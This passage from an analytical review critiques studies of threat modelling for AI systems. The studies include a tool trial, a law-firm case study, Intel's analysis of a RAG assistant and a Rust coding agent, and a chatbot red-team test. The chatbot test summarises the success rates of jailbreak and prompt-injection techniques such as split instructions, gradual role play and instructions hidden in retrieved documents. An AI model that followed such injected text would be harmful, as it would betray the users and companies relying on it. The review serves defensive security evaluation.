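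| Participant | Education | Knowledge of AI | Found all relevant threats | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data science | Practical | Yes | 55 |
| 2 | Data science | Practical | Yes | 70 |
| 3 | Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 85 |
| 4 | Software systems | Theoretical | No | 52.5 |
| 5 | Information systems | Little or none | No | 52.5 |
| 6 | Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 75 |
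| 7 | Law | Little or none | No | 45 |

A pharmacist with no security training found every threat the experts considered relevant, despite having trouble identifying the assets. In their summary of the experiment, von der Assen and colleagues write that participants "effectively identified all potential threats", but only four of the seven did. They don't report how many threats the other three missed.

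The mean usability score was 62.1, which von der Assen and colleagues describe as acceptable. It is below 68, the usual benchmark for an average product. The four successful participants gave the tool a mean score of 71, and the other three gave it 50.

Von der Assen and colleagues also think the results show the advantage of knowing about AI, since both data scientists succeeded. But the trial was too small to settle this, because if four of the seven participants had succeeded purely by luck, there would still have been a 29% chance that both data scientists were among them (4/7 × 3/6).

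A bigger problem is that the library already contained every threat on the experts' list, so a participant who accepted all 96 suggestions without reading them would have had perfect recall. The participants' recall therefore partly measures the library's coverage. If each expert threat corresponds to one entry, accepting everything would have given a precision of 44/96, or 46%. The participants had to discard irrelevant suggestions themselves, but the paper doesn't report how many false threats they kept, so their precision can't be compared with the students'.

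The study also had no control group. The experts can't serve as one because they had different training as well as different tools, and they wrote the reference list. A simple control would have been to give another group the same 96 threats on paper. If that group had done equally well, the list of 96 threats would explain the results, rather than the diagram editor or the automatic matching of assets to threats.

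### The law firm's losses

Von der Assen and colleagues also applied the tool at the legal advisory company that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. This application falls between an illustration and a trial, because an expert from the firm's field and a cloud architect did part of the work, but no one independently checked the results.

The tool helped narrow the analysis. The architect drew the planned system, and the tool identified ten assets. The company cared most about the confidentiality of customer data, which reduced the list to four assets. The tool then suggested six threats to that data. After the architect removed the threats that arise only while developing a model, three were left: sensitive data could leak through the prompts, appear in the model's output or be stolen from the existing customer database. The company already faced the last threat,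 so it concentrated on the other two. It considered all the suggested controls feasible, including removing names from prompts and having a person review each letter.

The narrowing also left out a source of risk. The architect set aside the case files because they came from an outside supplier and weren't directly critical to the company, but one of the risks the company later priced was a legal dispute over copyrighted material from those files.

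The simulated losses don't follow from the company's estimates. The gap for customer losses also appears in the other two risks:

| Risk | Incidents in ten years | Francs per incident | Highest number × highest cost | Tool's middle total | Tool's pessimistic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 200,000 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Customer losses | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
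| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 300,000 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

Losses exceed the pessimistic total in one simulation out of five. In all three rows, that total is higher than the top of the company's range for the number of incidents multiplied by the top of its range for the cost of each. Both values should rarely be that high at once, because the company was 90% or 95% confident in each range separately.

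The legal dispute is the easiest to check. The company was 95% confident that there would be no more than one dispute in ten years. A matching Poisson distribution has an average of about 0.36 disputes and a 70% chance of none, so the median total should be zero. The tool gives 292,027 francs instead, and its pessimistic total would require about two disputes near the top of the price range.

Matching the other two ranges in the same way gives averages of 1.1 fines and 3.15 incidents of customer loss. Multiplying each risk's average number of incidents by its average cost per incident gives an expected total of about 930,000 francs over ten years, based on the company's own estimates. The tool's middle totals for the three risks add up to about 2.25 million, more than twice as much. Middle totals don't add exactly as averages do, but that can't account for a gap this large. The gap matters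 because von der Assen and colleagues used the simulation to argue that the new system could pose a strategic risk.

### Intel's two illustrations

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply Intel's method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for a company's internal assistant. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant searches the company's documents for passages relevant to an employee's question and passes them to a language model along with the question. For this search, it stores the documents in a vector database as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. One filter checks the text before it reaches the language model, and another checks the answer.

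The analysis lists seven assets in a company's system for answering employees' questions: the documents, the embedding model, the vector database, the language model, its fine-tuning data, the questions and the answers. It then considers what could go wrong if somebody got past the login system, the filters or the database's access controls. It concludes that the documents and the database are well protected, but that carefully written prompts might get past the filters, so the company should concentrate on that risk.

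This is a sensible recommendation, but the case study hardly tests the method. The method's main novelty is its set of nine graded capabilities, which the case study mostly replaces with "read", "write", "contribute" and "execute", and "execute" isn't one of the nine. The summary table of capabilities and controls also omits three of the seven assets, including the fine-tuning data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built a program to match capabilities with attacks, but they give no results from running it on this system.

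The analysis of jailbreaking is also nearly circular. An attacker must be able to write the prompts, get past the filter and receive the unfiltered answer. Getting past the filter is most of the attack, so listing it as a requirement doesn't help the company judge whether the attack would succeed. A team with a current list of attacks on language models would probably have examined the filters too.

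The second illustration is an AI agent that writes and builds programs in Rust. The threat is dependency confusion, in which a build program downloads an attacker's public package instead of a private package with the same name. The example shows well how an attack can run through several assets, because the agent can both edit a project's files and start the build.

However, they list write access to the project's files as something the attacker needs, even though the attacker in their scenario only sends a prompt and the agent edits the file. In their method's terms, the attacker can influence the file but not write to it. If the library's entry required write access, the matching program would wrongly report the attack as out of scope for an outsider who can only send prompts.

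Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did both analyses themselves. They didn't compare their results with another method's or count the threats, so no one can calculate precision or recall.

### A chatbot before and after two fixes

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used the 2026 STRIDE-AI to assess a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open language model, in an isolated test environment.

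The researchers wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each one three times because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the answers independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

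Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then made two changes. They removed formatting codes from retrieved documents, and they marked off the retrieved text so that the model would treat it as material to read, not as instructions. The overall success rate of the attacks fell from 80% to 15%:

| Kind of attack | Success before | Runs out of 30 | Success after | Runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt to bypass the safety rules | 70% | 21 | 10% | 3 |
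| Instructions split into pieces | 90% | 27 | 20% | 6 |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 24 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Gradual role play | 85% | 25.5 | 20% | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved documents | 75% | 22.5 | 10% | 3 |

Three of these percentages can't be exact, because they don't correspond to a whole number of successful runs. The overall figure of 15% can't be exact either, since it would mean 22.5 successes in 150 runs. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz most likely rounded to the nearest 5% without mentioning it. In that case, the attacks succeeded between 119 and 121 times before the changes and 22 or 23 times afterwards, so the improvement is still large.

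The improvement reflects the effect of the two fixes, not the quality of the threat model. Both fixes are general precautions against hostile text, so a team could have made them without using STRIDE. To test the threat model, the researchers would have needed to compare the threats it listed with those another team found in the same chatbot.

The paper credits the threat model with predicting that hidden instructions in retrieved text would be a critical risk. But every kind of attack tested worked at least 70% of the time, so almost any prediction of a successful attack would have come true. A harder test would have included attacks that the threat model rated as unlikely. All five kinds also work through text that the chatbot reads, so the experiment did not test most of the framework's categories, including poisoned training data and impersonation of a model.

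A success rate of 15% isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, which was the success rate for a single attempt before the fixes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered their likelihood rating from 4 to 2 after the fixes, which makes sense only if the company also limits the number of attempts or notices the failed ones.

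The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one chatbot in one artificial setting and that different analysts might give different risk scores. They plan a study with several assessors.

### Later papers that mention STRIDE-AI

If unconnected teams applied STRIDE-AI, that would show, even without an experiment, that people can follow it without help from Mauri and Damiani. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 cite the method, but a citation is much weaker evidence than an application. Mehra and colleagues mention it as related work. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists both the 2021 and 2022 papers in its references.

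*ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a tool for finding threats to AI agents from system diagrams. Its comparison of methods lists Mauri and Damiani's work and, separately, "STRIDE-AI", which it credits to Zhou and colleagues. This looks like a mistaken citation, because the "STRIDE-AI" entry describes an asset-centred method for datasets and training environments, which fits Mauri and Damiani's 2021 paper. ASTRIDE itself takes a different approach and adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents.

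*AegisShield* (2025), which presents a threat modelling tool that relies on generative AI, comes closer to using the method. It compares the tool's output with published case studies, including Mauri and Damiani's 2022 paper. Using their analysis as a reference is risky because it can omit real threats. Their table for the solar power system, for example, has no entry for information disclosure, so a correct warning about stolen predictions would not match it.

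Other teams have chosen conventional STRIDE for machine learning. In *SecMLOps* (2026), a security engineer, a software architect and a data scientist identify a system's assets, then apply the six STRIDE categories to the elements of a data flow diagram. The data scientist supplies the weaknesses specific to machine learning. Mauri and Damiani wanted the same division of knowledge, but *SecMLOps* does not use their failure modes or tables.

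### The studies compared

In this table, "designers" means the people who developed the method:

| Study | System | Users | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauri and Damiani, STRIDE-AI | Failure prediction for solar plants | Designers | None | Threats listed for each asset; precision and recall unknown |
| von der Assen and colleagues, workshop | Healthcare data platform | Seven people without security training | Experts' list of 44 threats, but no control group | Four found all relevant threats; mean usability 62.1 |
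| von der Assen and colleagues, case study | Letter-writing assistant for a law firm | Designers, a domain expert and a cloud architect | None | Two main threats; simulated losses too high for the estimates |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Enterprise RAG and a Rust coding agent | Designers | None | Filters identified as a weak point; no threat counts |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Chatbot in a test environment | Designers | Before and after two fixes | Attack success down from 80% to 15% |
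| Tuma and colleagues | Truck software updates and a driving simulator | 13 practitioners in four teams | eSTRIDE and STRIDE | 23 high-priority threats with eSTRIDE, 10 with STRIDE |
| Scandariato and colleagues | Digital publishing system | 57 students | None | Precision 76–81%, recall 31–36% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Home monitoring system | 110 students | Two variants of STRIDE | Precision about 60%, recall 49% and 62% |
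| Mbaka and Tuma | Home monitoring system | 45 students | Two variants of STRIDE | Precision 40% and 43%, recall not measured |
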